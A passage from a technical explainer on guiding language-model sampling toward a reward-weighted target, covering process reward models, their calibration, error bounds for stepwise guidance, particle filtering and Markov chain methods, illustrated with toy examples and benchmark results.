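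Zhao and colleagues compared the four on small language models by measuring how far stepwise sampling with each learned $\hat V$ ended up from the target. The figures are KL divergences in nats, averaged over the sampler's outputs:

| Training method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Filling in missing text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 1.11 | 0.55 | 23.9 |
| Soft Bellman | 1.52 | 0.94 | 31.4 |
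| Classifier (SIXO) | 1.71 | 0.73 | 20.3 |
| Rollouts (FUDGE) | 3.24 | 1.01 | 60.9 |

Rollout regression did worst on all three tasks, probably because the reference model seldom writes anything with a high weight, so the network learns little from most rollouts. None of the methods did well on the third task, where the model had to write 15 tokens that led naturally into 10 given ones. The tasks did not include mathematical reasoning, where training data usually comes from rollouts.

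### What process reward models learn to predict

Companies rarely disclose how they train the process reward models they use internally, so most evidence concerns open models and published methods. Many of these models are not trained to estimate $V^*$.

One large group predicts whether each step is correct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes the usual training data as solutions in which someone has marked the first wrong step, since it is often unclear what "correct" means after that point. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) gives the rule that every step before the first error counts as correct and every later one as incorrect. These labels don't distinguish between valid openings such as A and B, and they mark a step with a mistake as incorrect even if the model would probably notice and repair it.

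Other models learn from rollouts. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) distinguishes a soft label, the fraction of rollouts that succeed, from a hard label, which is 1 if at least one succeeds and 0 otherwise. For a right-or-wrong reward, the average soft label is $V^*$. The average hard label over $K$ rollouts is $1-(1-V^*)^K$, the pass@K formula. With eight rollouts in the toy problem, the hard labels average 0.57 for A and 0.999 for B, so B scores less than twice as high as A, although its true value is six times as high. Stepwise sampling with these scores would open with B 30% of the time instead of 60%.

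*SCAN* (2025), which uses hard labels, points out that rollouts measure whether the model writing them can reach the answer. It treats this as a source of noise because a step may be correct even if the model fails to reach the answer from it. For guidance, this dependence on the model is an advantage, provided that the reference model writes the rollouts. If a stronger model writes them, $\hat V$ favors approaches that only the stronger model can finish.

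Small numbers of rollouts also make the labels noisy. If the true success rate is 0.1, all eight rollouts fail 43% of the time. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) argues that training on the observed fraction can make a model fit this noise, and that treating the label as a count of successes is better. But if the model outputs a single probability, training on the likelihood of the count gives the usual loss multiplied by the number of rollouts. The count therefore helps only when the number of rollouts varies or the model also predicts its own uncertainty.

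Some developers deliberately design scores that measure more than the chance of eventual success. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes process advantage verifiers, which add to the success estimate a term for how much the latest step improved another model's chance of success. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) describes a single model trained to predict both the correctness of the latest step and the chance of eventual success.

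### Calibration

A process reward model is calibrated if the reference model succeeds 70% of the time when it continues from prefixes scored 0.7. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, found that open process reward models tend to overestimate success, especially when a weak model is solving hard problems. This is partly because the chance of success depends on which model will finish the solution, but the process reward model's input is only the text, so it gives the same score whether a 1-billion-parameter or an 8-billion-parameter model will continue.

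They tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an open process reward model, on solutions by six small language models. *Distributional Process Reward Models* later did the same with the same six. Both measured the calibration error by grouping predictions of similar size and averaging the gap between predicted and actual success rates. The ranges cover the six models:

| Scores | MATH500 | AIME 2024–25 (harder) |
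|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected, Park and colleagues | 0.10–0.28 | 0.24–0.51 |
| Corrected by quantile regression, Park and colleagues | 0.09–0.15 | 0.004–0.10 |
| Uncorrected, *Distributional Process Reward Models* | 0.17–0.44 | 0.56–0.77 |
| Corrected by quantile regression, *Distributional Process Reward Models* | 0.05–0.38 | 0.42–0.55 |
| Corrected by optimal transport, *Distributional Process Reward Models* | 0.03–0.24 | 0.09–0.42 |

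Quantile regression retrains the last layer of the process reward model on rollouts to predict a range for the success probability. Optimal transport learns a map from the raw scores to the observed success rates. Both papers find large errors in the raw scores, but their results differ on how well quantile regression works on hard problems. Park and colleagues report errors of at most 0.10 on AIME, while the other paper's version of their method leaves errors above 0.4.

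Overestimated scores are most harmful when a method uses them to decide how many samples to draw. With uncorrected scores, Park and colleagues' rule drew about one of the 64 samples allowed per MATH500 problem, and the smallest model got 23% of the problems right, compared with 48% for a fixed best-of-64. With corrected scores, the rule used 64% of the full budget and the model got 46% right.

Stepwise sampling depends only on the ratios between the scores of competing next steps, so a model's calibration error doesn't show how well it guides sampling. Halving both scores in the toy problem would change nothing. A model that gives every prefix the average success rate has a calibration error of zero but is useless for guidance. Errors on AIME can be very small because the weakest model solves almost nothing there, which makes a constant prediction near zero nearly perfect. Uneven overestimation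 hurts guidance because it changes these ratios. If A's score rises from 0.1 to 0.7 and B's from 0.6 to 0.9, B's advantage shrinks from a factor of 6 to about 1.3.

A better approximation of $V^*$ does not necessarily produce more correct answers. Golowich and colleagues first studied a task in which $V^*$ is known exactly. The reference and target are the same language model with different prompts, and the value of a prefix is the ratio of its probabilities under the two. The researchers corrupted these values to varying degrees and ran a particle method, which extends several trajectories together. As expected, its output was further from the target when the values were less accurate.

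On ten MATH500 problems, they then made the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B more or less extreme. Settings further from the true target often gave higher accuracy. They suspect that extreme scores are better at eliminating wrong partial solutions but also lose some kinds of correct solution. In the toy problem, a sampler that always opened with B and then conditioned on success would show the same effect, since every answer would be correct but the total variation distance from the target would be 0.4.

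### How errors persist under plain guidance

Suppose a learned model overestimates the value of brute force and underestimates that of the substitution, with $\hat V(A)=0.3$ and $\hat V(B)=0.2$. Stepwise sampling then weights the openings by 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so it chooses A with probability 0.86 and B with 0.14. If an exact checker guides the last step, every finished trajectory is still correct, but the split among them is 0.86/0.14 instead of the target 0.4/0.6, a total variation distance of 0.46.

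If instead the model writes the ending unaided, the guided sampler succeeds 0.86 × 0.1 + 0.14 × 0.6, or 17% of the time, which is less than the 20% it achieves without guidance. Exact values for the first step would give 40%. Running the sampler more often does not help, because each run draws from the same wrong distribution.

The sampler does receive evidence of its mistake. After choosing A, it finds that the next-step scores average 0.1, although $\hat V(A)$ was 0.3. Plain guidance rescales the next-step probabilities to sum to 1 and discards this discrepancy. Write $\bar V(s_{1:t})$ for the average of $\hat V$ one step after $s_{1:t}$. If $\hat V=\phi$ for finished trajectories, the distribution that plain guidance samples from is

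$$\hat\pi(s_{1:T})=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_{1:T})\,\phi(s_{1:T})}{\bar V(\text{start})}\,\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}\frac{\hat V(s_{1:t})}{\bar V(s_{1:t})}$$

The product is the bias, which is 0.3/0.1 = 3 for a trajectory that starts with A and 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 for one that starts with B. The odds of A over B are therefore 6 to 1 instead of 2 to 3, which is 9 times what they should be. Particle and Markov chain methods use these ratios to correct the bias.

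Small errors can compound over a long solution. If each of 999 ratios is 1.01, their product is about 21,000. If errors of the same size are independent and equally likely to be upward or downward, they mostly cancel, and the product typically stays within a factor of about 1.4 of 1. How badly plain guidance fails therefore depends on both how large the model's errors are and whether they are systematic.

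### How accurate the scores must be

Zhu and Lu measure the quality of $\hat V$ by its Bellman error $\varepsilon$, the smallest number for which

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\le\frac{\hat V(s_{1:t})}{\bar V(s_{1:t})}\le 1+\varepsilon$$

holds at every unfinished trajectory. The true value function has $\varepsilon=0$. In the toy problem, the ratios of 3 and 1/3 give $\varepsilon=2$.

They prove that after $t$ steps, plain guidance is within total variation distance $2t\varepsilon$ of the distribution proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\cdot\hat V$, which is the target at the end of the solution. Each step adds at most $2\varepsilon$ of error, and sampling further steps cannot increase the existing error. For 100 steps and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the final distance is at most 0.2. The bound gives no information once $\varepsilon$ reaches $1/(2t)$, as it does in the toy example. The bound can also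 be very loose. Halving both true scores in the toy problem gives $\varepsilon=1$, yet guidance remains exact because the common factor of $1/2$ cancels.

A poor bound for plain guidance would matter less if a cleverer algorithm could always make up for bad scores. Zhu and Lu prove that none can in the worst case. Their result covers any sampler that may draw next steps from the reference model and look up $\hat V$ for the prefixes it visits. To get within total variation distance 1/3 of the target on every problem, such a sampler needs time that grows at least in proportion to

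- $L^{2T/3}$, if the only guarantee is that $\hat V$ changes by at most a factor of $L$ per step, so that the intermediate scores may be useless;
- $(1+\varepsilon)^{2T/3}$, if the Bellman error is also at most $\varepsilon$.

Better scores thus reduce the base of the exponential. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the second expression is about 575 for 100 steps and about $4\times10^{27}$ for 1,000. With $\varepsilon=1/T$, it never exceeds $e^{2/3}$, or about 1.95, however long the solution. The threshold is therefore an error of order $1/T$. Particle and chain methods can reach the target in polynomial time below this threshold, but above it the worst-case time grows faster than any polynomial in $T$ once $T\varepsilon$ grows faster than $\log T$.

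The hard problems in the proof work like a combination lock. Each step has $L$ equally likely options, and one particular sequence of the first $2T/3$ steps is the secret combination. During those steps $\hat V$ equals 1 everywhere, so it does not help find the combination. In the last third, $\hat V$ rises by a factor of $L$ per step after the secret sequence and falls by a factor of $L$ per step after any other. The final weights therefore differ by a factor of $L^{2T/3}$, just enough to give the secret sequence slightly more than half of the target's probability. A sampler cannot be close to the target unless it finds this sequence, which requires searching through $L^{2T/3}$ sequences, or about a million with two options per step and 30 steps.

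For the second bound, Zhu and Lu replace $L$ with $1+\varepsilon$. This would require a problem with 1.1 options per step when $\varepsilon=0.1$, and they only assert that the proof extends beyond whole numbers. For $\varepsilon$ below 1, the proof is easy to repair by giving every step two options and shortening the secret sequence until the final weights again give it half of the target. The resulting bound is at least as strong, apart from rounding.

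The theorem shows that such problems exist, but it doesn't show that mathematics or programming problems are like them. A real solution usually shows some sign of progress before it is two-thirds finished, and a learned $\hat V$ can detect that. $\varepsilon$ is also a worst-case measure, so a single badly scored prefix determines it even if the model would almost never write that prefix. Golowich and colleagues show that particle methods can succeed under the weaker condition that $\hat V$ is close to $V^*$ on average over the prefixes that matter to the target.

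## Particle and Markov chain methods for sampling from the target

Stepwise guidance builds one trajectory and never revises it, so it can't recover if bad scores lead it to the wrong opening, and repeated runs have the same bias. Particle methods and Markov chain methods use extra computation to correct this. Particle methods extend many unfinished trajectories in parallel and shift computation between them. Markov chain methods keep one trajectory and revise it repeatedly. Both can get arbitrarily close to the target even with an imperfect $\hat V$, as long as the exact weight $\phi$ is available for finished trajectories.

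### Sequential Monte Carlo step by step

Sequential Monte Carlo, also known as particle filtering, works on $K$ unfinished trajectories at once, called particles. For each step of the solution it does three things:

1. **Extend.** The reference model adds one step to every particle.
2. **Weight.** Each particle gets the weight $\hat V(\text{new})/\hat V(\text{old})$, the factor by which the latest step changed its score.
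3. **Resample.** The method draws $K$ particles with replacement, with probabilities proportional to the weights. Some particles get several copies and others disappear.

At the last step $\phi$ replaces $\hat V(\text{new})$, and the method returns one finished particle, drawn in proportion to its weight.

With 1,000 particles on the earlier toy problem and its bad scores, $\hat V(A)=0.3$ and $\hat V(B)=0.2$, about 800 particles open with brute force (A) and 200 with the substitution (B). They all start from the same prompt, so $\hat V(\text{start})$ is a common factor, and the weights of an A and a B are in the ratio 0.3 to 0.2. Resampling leaves about 857 As and 143 Bs, the same bad split that stepwise guidance produces. The model then finishes every particle, and about 86 As (10% of 857) and 86 Bs (60% of 143) are correct. The final weight $\phi/\hat V$ is 1/0.3 = 3.33 for a correct A,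 1/0.2 = 5 for a correct B, and 0 for a wrong answer. Since there are about as many correct As as correct Bs, their total weights are in the ratio 3.33 to 5, which is the target's 0.4/0.6 split.

This works for any positive scores because the weights along a trajectory multiply to

$$\frac{\hat V(s_1)}{\hat V(\text{start})}\cdot\frac{\hat V(s_{1:2})}{\hat V(s_1)}\cdots\frac{\phi(s_{1:T})}{\hat V(s_{1:T-1})}=\frac{\phi(s_{1:T})}{\hat V(\text{start})}$$

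The intermediate scores cancel, so they don't affect the output distribution for very large $K$, but they do affect efficiency. With the bad scores, about 171 of the 1,000 particles end up correct, compared with 200 with no scores and 400 with the exact values.

The extension step can also sample from a distribution other than the reference model. Zhu and Lu give the general weight, which is $\hat V(\text{new})/\hat V(\text{old})$ multiplied by the ratio of the step's probability under the reference model to its probability under the distribution that produced it. If stepwise guidance produces the steps, this weight simplifies to $\bar V(\text{old})/\hat V(\text{old})$, where $\bar V$ is the average score one step later. Plain guidance discards this weight, which in the toy problem is 1/3 after A and 3 after B.

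### Particle degeneracy

With few particles, resampling can eliminate a good line of reasoning by chance. Suppose there are ten particles, eight As and two Bs. Each of the ten draws picks an A with probability 0.857, so there is a 21% chance that all ten pick an A and every B is lost. The method only extends surviving particles, so B cannot return. With 100 particles, 20 of them Bs, the chance of losing every B is about two in ten million.

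Repeated resampling reduces diversity even if every weight is equal, and uneven weights speed this up. With equal weights, drawing $K$ particles with replacement misses about 37% of them each time. After roughly $2K$ rounds, on average, all the remaining particles descend from a single particle and share its opening. Statisticians call this particle degeneracy. Because of it, 32 finished particles may contain much less information than 32 independent solutions, so a majority vote among them can look more decisive than it should.

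Without any resampling, the weights multiply from step to step until one particle has nearly all of the total weight. A common compromise is to resample only when the weights have become very uneven. Another is systematic resampling, which Golowich and colleagues used in their mathematics experiments. It spaces the $K$ draws evenly, so each particle gets its expected number of copies, rounded up or down. A particle with an expected 1.1 copies always survives, and when the weights are equal, no particle is lost.

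### How many particles the guarantees require

Zhu and Lu bound the number of particles in terms of the Bellman error $\varepsilon$ and the largest factor $L$ by which $\hat V$ can change in one step. To get within total variation distance $\delta$ of the target, it is enough to have

$$K\ge\frac{L^6\,T\,(1+\varepsilon)^{6(T-1)}}{2\delta}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is of order $1/T$, the exponential factor stays below a constant, and the total work is of order $L^6T^2/\delta$. This is polynomial in the length of the solution, whereas rejection sampling can take exponential time. But the constants are large. For 100 steps with $\varepsilon=0.01$, $L=2$ and $\delta=0.1$, the formula gives about 12 million particles. The formula also excludes weights of zero, because they make $L$ infinite, so it covers a right-or-wrong checker only in the exponential form.

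Golowich and colleagues need $\hat V$ to be accurate only on average. They prove that the total variation distance between the output and the target is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{T^2\,C_{\text{act}}\,(C_{\chi^2}+1)}{K}}$$

where $T$ is the number of steps (they write $H$), $K$ is the number of particles, and the other two terms describe the problem:

- $C_{\text{act}}$, the action-level coverage, is the largest factor by which the target raises the probability of any single next step. This factor equals $V^*(\text{new})/V^*(\text{old})$.
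- $C_{\chi^2}$ measures the error of the scores. For each length $t$, we compare the target's distribution over prefixes, $\pi^*_t$, with the distribution $\hat\pi_t$ proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\cdot\hat V$. The measure is the chi-squared divergence, the average of $\pi^*_t/\hat\pi_t$ over prefixes from the target, minus 1. $C_{\chi^2}$ is its largest value over all lengths.

In the toy problem, conditioning on success raises the probability of a correct ending after A from 0.1 to 1, so $C_{\text{act}}=10$. The scores give the openings probabilities of 0.857 and 0.143, while the target gives them 0.4 and 0.6, so $C_{\chi^2}=0.4^2/0.857+0.6^2/0.143-1$, or about 1.71. The bound is then roughly $\sqrt{108/K}$. This is uninformative below 108 particles, and guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.1 takes about 10,800.

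Action-level coverage matters because it can stay small even when complete correct trajectories are very rare. In the earlier example with a 0.8 chance of getting each step right, the target multiplies each correct step's probability by only 1.25, but multiplies the probability of a complete 50-step solution by about 70,000. Rohatgi and colleagues state that the action-level factor never exceeds the factor for whole trajectories. The toy problem is a counterexample. Its action-level factor is 10 and its trajectory factor is 5, because the target first lowers the probability of A.

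With exact scores, the bound gives 312,500 particles for a distance of 0.1 in the 50-step example, more than the 70,000 attempts rejection sampling needs. At 100 steps, it gives 1.25 million particles, while rejection sampling needs about 4.9 billion attempts. The bound is very pessimistic for this example because all correct prefixes have equal weight, so a run fails only if every particle makes a mistake at the same step. With ten particles, the chance of this is one in ten million per step.

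The chi-squared divergence is sensitive to rare prefixes whose values $\hat V$ severely underestimates, and a few of them can make it infinite. For such cases, Golowich and colleagues prove a second bound. For a threshold $M$, this bound sums, over all lengths, the share of the target's prefixes that are at least $M$ times as likely under $\pi^*_t$ as under $\hat\pi_t$. These prefixes contribute only their share to the error, however severely $\hat V$ underestimates their values.

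### Why perfect scores do not give perfect samples

If $\hat V$ is exact, stepwise guidance samples from the target with a single trajectory. Surprisingly, sequential Monte Carlo needs more than one particle even then, and Golowich and colleagues construct a problem where it needs on the order of $\sqrt T$ particles.

In their example, every step is a fair coin flip under the reference model and each head doubles the final weight, so under the target each flip lands heads with probability 2/3. With two particles, if one flips heads and the other tails, heads gets 2/3 of the next generation. Heads gets all of it if both flip heads and none if both flip tails. On average heads gets 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 1, or 0.583. This is below 2/3 because the method rescales the weights to sum to 1 within each generation, which discards the fact that a generation of two heads was better than average.

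The shortfall is at least about $0.15/K$ per step. For ten particles and 10,000 steps, that is about 150 heads, while the number of heads naturally varies with a standard deviation of 47. The output therefore hardly overlaps with the target.

Their remedy adds rejection sampling. To build each new generation, the modified method picks a random particle from the previous one, extends it by one step, and accepts the result with probability

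$$\frac{\hat V(\text{new})}{\eta\,\hat V(\text{old})}$$

where $\eta$ is at least the largest factor by which $\hat V$ can rise in one step. It continues until it has accepted $K$ extensions. Each extension now succeeds or fails without reference to the other particles. The error is at most the sum over steps of $\sqrt{D_{\chi^2}(\pi^*_t\,\|\,\hat\pi_t)}$, divided by $\sqrt K$, so it is zero for exact scores even with one particle. For the toy problem with the bad scores, this bound needs 171 particles to guarantee a distance of 0.1, where the ordinary method's bound needed 10,800. The price is about $\eta$ attempted extensions for each accepted one.

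A second modification uses the information that rescaling discards. The product of all the generations' average weights and $\hat V(\text{start})$ is an estimate $\hat W$ of the normalizer $Z$. In the 1,000-particle example it is 0.28 × 0.714 = 0.20, the true success rate. For any $K$, the outputs have exactly the target distribution if each run counts in proportion to its $\hat W$. So Golowich and colleagues accept a run's output with a probability proportional to $\hat W$, up to a cap, and otherwise restart. If $\hat V$ is within a constant factor of $V^*$ everywhere, the number of particles needed then grows only with the logarithm of $1/\delta$.

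No such modification makes the required number of particles independent of length. A particle method lacks lookahead if it uses only the scores it has seen so far to decide which prefixes to keep. Golowich and colleagues prove that with at most $\log T/(4\log\log T)$ particles, every method without lookahead fails on some problem when $T$ is large enough, even though $C_{\text{act}}=2$ and every score is within a factor of about 20 of the truth. A method fails here if some set of outcomes has probability at least $1/2$ under the target but less than $T^{-1/5}$ under the method's output distribution.

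The proof uses scores that don't show whether the first choice in a block of steps was good until the end of the block. The steps in between contain a smaller problem of the same kind. The method can either put all its particles on one option without knowing whether it is good, or divide them and have too few for the smaller problem. The resulting lower bound is mainly of theoretical interest, since it is only 1.3 particles for a million steps. The gap between it and the upper bounds, which grow at least linearly in $T$, remains open.

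### Particles on mathematics problems

Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs*, tested particle filtering on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Four small open models wrote the solutions, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the process reward model from the calibration studies, scored them. The main rival was DVTS, a version of beam search that explores several separate search trees. Beam search keeps the highest-scoring prefixes at each step and drops the rest. With a budget of 64 solutions, the percentages correct on MATH500 were:

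| Model | Single answer | Best-of-N | DVTS | Particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.8 | 46.6 | 52.8 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9 | 58.6 | 65.7 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.0 | 82.6 | 83.4 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.6 | 83.0 | 85.4 | 87.0 |

The particle method scored highest in every row. It beat DVTS by 7 to 9 points with the two general-purpose Llama models, but by only about 2 with the two Qwen models, which specialize in mathematics. On AIME it solved one or two more problems than DVTS with each model, too small a difference to mean much.

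The paper's headline claim of 4 to 16 times better scaling comes from comparing budgets with DVTS. To match the accuracy of 8 particles, DVTS needed a budget of 32 with the smallest Llama model and 128 with the larger one. The range therefore describes an advantage over one kind of search at particular accuracy levels, not a general speed-up over best-of-N.

Their algorithm also differs from the one above in that it resamples in proportion to the exponential of each particle's current score, without dividing by the previous score. If one prefix scores 0.9 and another 0.1, the first gets only 2.2 times as many draws. Early scores never cancel, so their errors remain in the output however many particles are used. The theorems above therefore do not cover this method, and its success is evidence that resampling partial solutions helps, not that the method samples accurately from the target.

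Puri and colleagues argue that random resampling makes the method less vulnerable than search to a flawed reward model, because a high-scoring partial solution gets more copies without replacing all the others. Results still depended heavily on the choice of reward model and how it was used. Having the process reward model score the whole partial solution as one block of text worked better than scoring each step separately and taking the product, the minimum or the last score.

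Golowich and colleagues first tested their theory on prompt switching, the two-prompt task from the previous section. Qwen3-0.6B wrote 64 tokens of a story, using 32 particles. They created 50 versions of $\hat V$ by making the early scores favor a different style, such as a news article. Across these versions, the error in the scores correlated with the error in the samples at 0.81. In a second set of runs, they kept the scores exact and varied the target prompt, and the sampling error rose as action-level coverage got worse. With 2 to 128 particles, the method consistently beat both best-of-N and a version without resampling.

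Their measure of sampling error compares average log-probabilities under the two prompts. Different distributions can have the same averages, so a low value doesn't prove that the samples are right. They used it because 32 particles are far too few to match the full distribution.

They compared 32 particles with best-of-32 on individual math problems, running each method 100 times per problem with a small Qwen2.5 model. Each step was a block of up to 64 tokens for MATH500 and 128 for AIME. They cut each block back to the last line break, period or similar mark, because the process reward model gave unreliable scores for text that ended mid-expression. Both methods returned the finished solution with the highest score. The particle method did at least as well as best-of-32 on the great majority of MATH500 problems and better on most AIME problems, so the average gain did not come from just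 a few problems.

The theory doesn't explain this gain well. As the previous section described, more extreme scores often increased both the distributional error and the accuracy, possibly because they remove some kinds of correct solution along with the wrong ones. Losing those solutions doesn't hurt someone who needs only one right answer, but it counts in full toward the total variation distance. Golowich and colleagues also report chi-squared divergences far larger than the number of particles in their prompt-switching experiments. The bound above is useless there, but the particles still helped. They conclude that a better theory would measure only whether a method covers some part of the target.

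### The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm

Markov chain methods start from a finished trajectory and revise it. At each iteration, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm takes the current trajectory $s$ and draws a proposal $s'$ from some distribution $q(s'\mid s)$. It moves to $s'$ with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{\pi^*(s')\,q(s\mid s')}{\pi^*(s)\,q(s'\mid s)}\right\}$$

and otherwise stays at $s$. Both $\pi^*(s')$ and $\pi^*(s)$ contain the factor $1/Z$, which cancels, so the algorithm never needs the normalizer. The rule ensures that, once the chain has the target distribution, moves from $s$ to $s'$ are exactly as common as moves from $s'$ to $s$. The target distribution therefore stays the same from one iteration to the next. If the chain can get from any trajectory to any other, it converges to the target from every starting point.

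Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, use this algorithm in a method called QAlign. It picks a position in the current response uniformly at random, keeps everything before it, and has the reference model write a new ending. The reference model's probability for the new ending appears once in $\pi^*(s')$ and once in the proposal probability, so it cancels, as does the probability of the old ending. The acceptance probability reduces to

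$$\min\left\{1,\ \exp\!\left(\frac{r(s')-r(s)}{\beta}\right)\frac{|s|}{|s'|}\right\}$$

where $|s|$ is the length of the response. The length ratio appears because a position in a longer response has a smaller chance of selection. QAlign therefore needs only a reward for finished responses and a model that can continue a given text. It doesn't need token probabilities or a process reward model, so it could run on a closed model through a programming interface.

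In the toy problem, suppose correct solutions have weight 1 and wrong ones have weight 0, and the chain currently holds a correct solution that opens with A. Half the time it rewrites the whole solution, and the new solution is correct and opens with B with probability 0.12, so the chain makes this move with probability 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06 per iteration. The reverse move has probability 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04. The target gives A probability 0.4 and B probability 0.6, so the two moves balance, since 0.4 × 0.06 = 0.6 × 0.04.

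The mixing time is the number of iterations the chain takes to get within a chosen distance of the target. Here each iteration removes 0.06 + 0.04 = 10% of the remaining distance. Starting from A, the chain takes 39 iterations to get within 0.01 of the target and 61 to get within 0.001. Each further tenfold reduction in distance takes about 22 more iterations.

Mixing can be much slower on long solutions. To replace the opening of a 100-step solution, the chain must pick the first of 100 positions and then generate a complete new solution about as good as the current one. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, this happens about once in 100,000 iterations. Until then, the chain changes only the later steps. Faria and Smith acknowledge that keeping the beginning of the response limits how fast the chain explores. They prove convergence in the limit but give no bound on the mixing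 time.

In their experiments QAlign collects the chain's samples and takes a majority vote on the final answer. For open-ended tasks, it returns the response with the most wording in common with the others. The model was Tülu3-8B-SFT, an open instruction-tuned model, with the general-purpose reward model from the same project. Each method had 1,024 samples, and the benchmarks covered mathematics, knowledge, misleading questions and following instructions. The last column leaves out the instruction-following benchmark:

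| Method | MATH500 | Average of five benchmarks | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 31.6 | 53.5 | 52.1 |
| Majority vote | 49.4 | 62.3 | 59.7 |
| Reward-weighted vote | 53.0 | 59.2 | 61.6 |
| QAlign | 58.0 | 67.1 | 65.0 |

QAlign differs from best-of-N in both its sampling distribution and its use of a vote, so the reward-weighted vote is a fairer comparison. With enough samples, that vote would return the same answer as QAlign, because both estimate the most likely answer under the same target. QAlign's lead of about five points on MATH500 therefore suggests that 1,024 chain samples represented the target better than 1,024 reweighted independent ones. But on GSM-Symbolic, a set of altered school mathematics problems, QAlign only matched a plain majority vote. That test used another model, whose specially trained reward model was less reliable.

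Faria and Smith chose $\beta$ so that the chain accepted about half of its proposals on a sample of training problems. This keeps the chain moving but makes the target depend partly on what is easy to sample, not only on how much weight the reward should have.

### Correcting stepwise guidance with a chain

A chain can also use scores for unfinished work. Zhu and Lu let stepwise guidance write each proposal from beginning to end. At every step, the sampler draws $M$ candidates from the reference model, picks one with probability proportional to its score, and records the average score $\bar Z_t$ of the candidates. The product

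$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\hat V(s_{1:t})}{\bar Z_t}$$

measures how strongly guidance favored the trajectory. The chain accepts a new trajectory with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{\phi(s')/w'}{\phi(s)/w}\right\}$$

so it is reluctant to leave trajectories that guidance produces too rarely.

With the bad scores in the toy problem and enough candidates to make the averages exact, guidance proposes a correct A with probability 0.857 and a correct B with probability 0.143. The ratio $\phi/w$ is nine times as large for B, so the chain always accepts a move from A to B but accepts a move from B to A only one time in nine. Each iteration removes about 24% of the remaining distance to the target, compared with 10% for the suffix chain, but needs many more candidates and scores.

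The correction is valid even for small $M$, because the rule uses the averages of the candidates actually drawn. But rough averages make $w$ noisy, and the chain can get stuck on a trajectory with an unusually high ratio. Zhu and Lu use on the order of $T^2$ candidates per step to prevent this. If the Bellman error is of order $1/T$, the total work is of order $LT^3$ times logarithmic factors, and the number of iterations grows with $\log(1/\delta)$. The guarantee allows for a small chance that the averages are inaccurate.

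### Backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues build a chain that can delete its latest step instead of waiting for the end. Their algorithm, VGB, walks on the tree of all prefixes. From a prefix $s_{1:t}$ it makes one of two kinds of move:

- forward to a next step, with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_{1:t})\,\hat V(s_{1:t+1})$, as in stepwise guidance;
- back to $s_{1:t-1}$, with probability proportional to $\hat V(s_{1:t})$.

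From a finished solution it can only go back. For technical reasons it also stays where it is half the time.

In the toy problem, after the walk opens A, the forward moves have a total weight of 0.1 and the backward move has a weight of 0.3, so when the walk moves, it backtracks 75% of the time. After B, the weights are 0.6 and 0.2, so it backtracks only 25% of the time. A's inflated score makes the walk enter A too often, but also makes it leave again.

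These effects balance exactly. In the long run, the walk crosses the link between a prefix and its parent in both directions at a rate proportional to the prefix's $\pi_{\text{ref}}\cdot\hat V$. A finished solution has only one link, so the walk visits it in proportion to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\cdot\phi$, which is the target. The intermediate scores affect only how much time the walk spends on unfinished solutions. In the toy problem, the walk spends 21% of its time at finished solutions, and that time is split 0.4/0.6 between them.

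The guarantee requires every score to be within a factor $1+\varepsilon_V$ of the true value. After on the order of $T^2(1+\varepsilon_V)^4\log(1/\delta)$ moves, up to further logarithmic factors, the walk is at a finished solution with probability at least $1/(8(1+\varepsilon_V)T)$. Conditional on this, the solution's distribution is within $\delta$ of the target. Repeating the walk until it ends at a finished solution takes about $T^3$ moves in total, and a variant that spends more time at finished solutions reduces this to about $T^2$.

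This condition is weaker than a Bellman error of order $1/T$. A Bellman error of $\varepsilon$ keeps $\hat V$ within a factor of $(1+\varepsilon)^T$ of $V^*$, which is at most $e$ when $\varepsilon=1/T$. But $\hat V$ can stay within a constant factor of $V^*$ even when the Bellman error is much larger. In one of Rohatgi and colleagues' examples, a text may contain the letters a and b but not c, and $\hat V$ is too high by a factor of $1+\varepsilon_V$ whenever the text so far ends in a. With $\varepsilon_V=0.1$ and 1,000 letters, the Bellman error is about 0.05, fifty times $1/T$. Stepwise guidance then writes a about 524 times instead of 500, and its output distribution is about 0.55 from the target in total variation distance. VGB has no such bias. It can succeed here, despite the lower bound from the previous section, because the errors don't accumulate along a trajectory as they do in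 the combination-lock problems.

If the errors are bounded only on average and the exact $\phi$ is unavailable, Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, that VGB gives most of the target's typical solutions a probability not too much smaller than the target does. Golowich and colleagues show that, under the same average bound, sequential Monte Carlo gets close to the target in total variation if action-level coverage is bounded and the exact $\phi$ is available.

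In the experiments, VGB stopped at the first finished solution, which saves time but biases the result. In the toy problem, this shortcut yields B 33% of the time, compared with 14% for stepwise guidance and 60% for the target. VGB still did better than stepwise guidance on several measures. When Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function, the error in the distribution of their lengths was 70 for VGB and 92 for stepwise guidance, on the paper's scale. Differences in the types of data in the test cases were within the noise. In a task of completing sequences of brackets, no setting of either of two blockwise guidance methods beat VGB on both accuracy and diversity. These are small tasks, and the researchers say that the benefits mostly require extra computation.

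### Particles and chains compared

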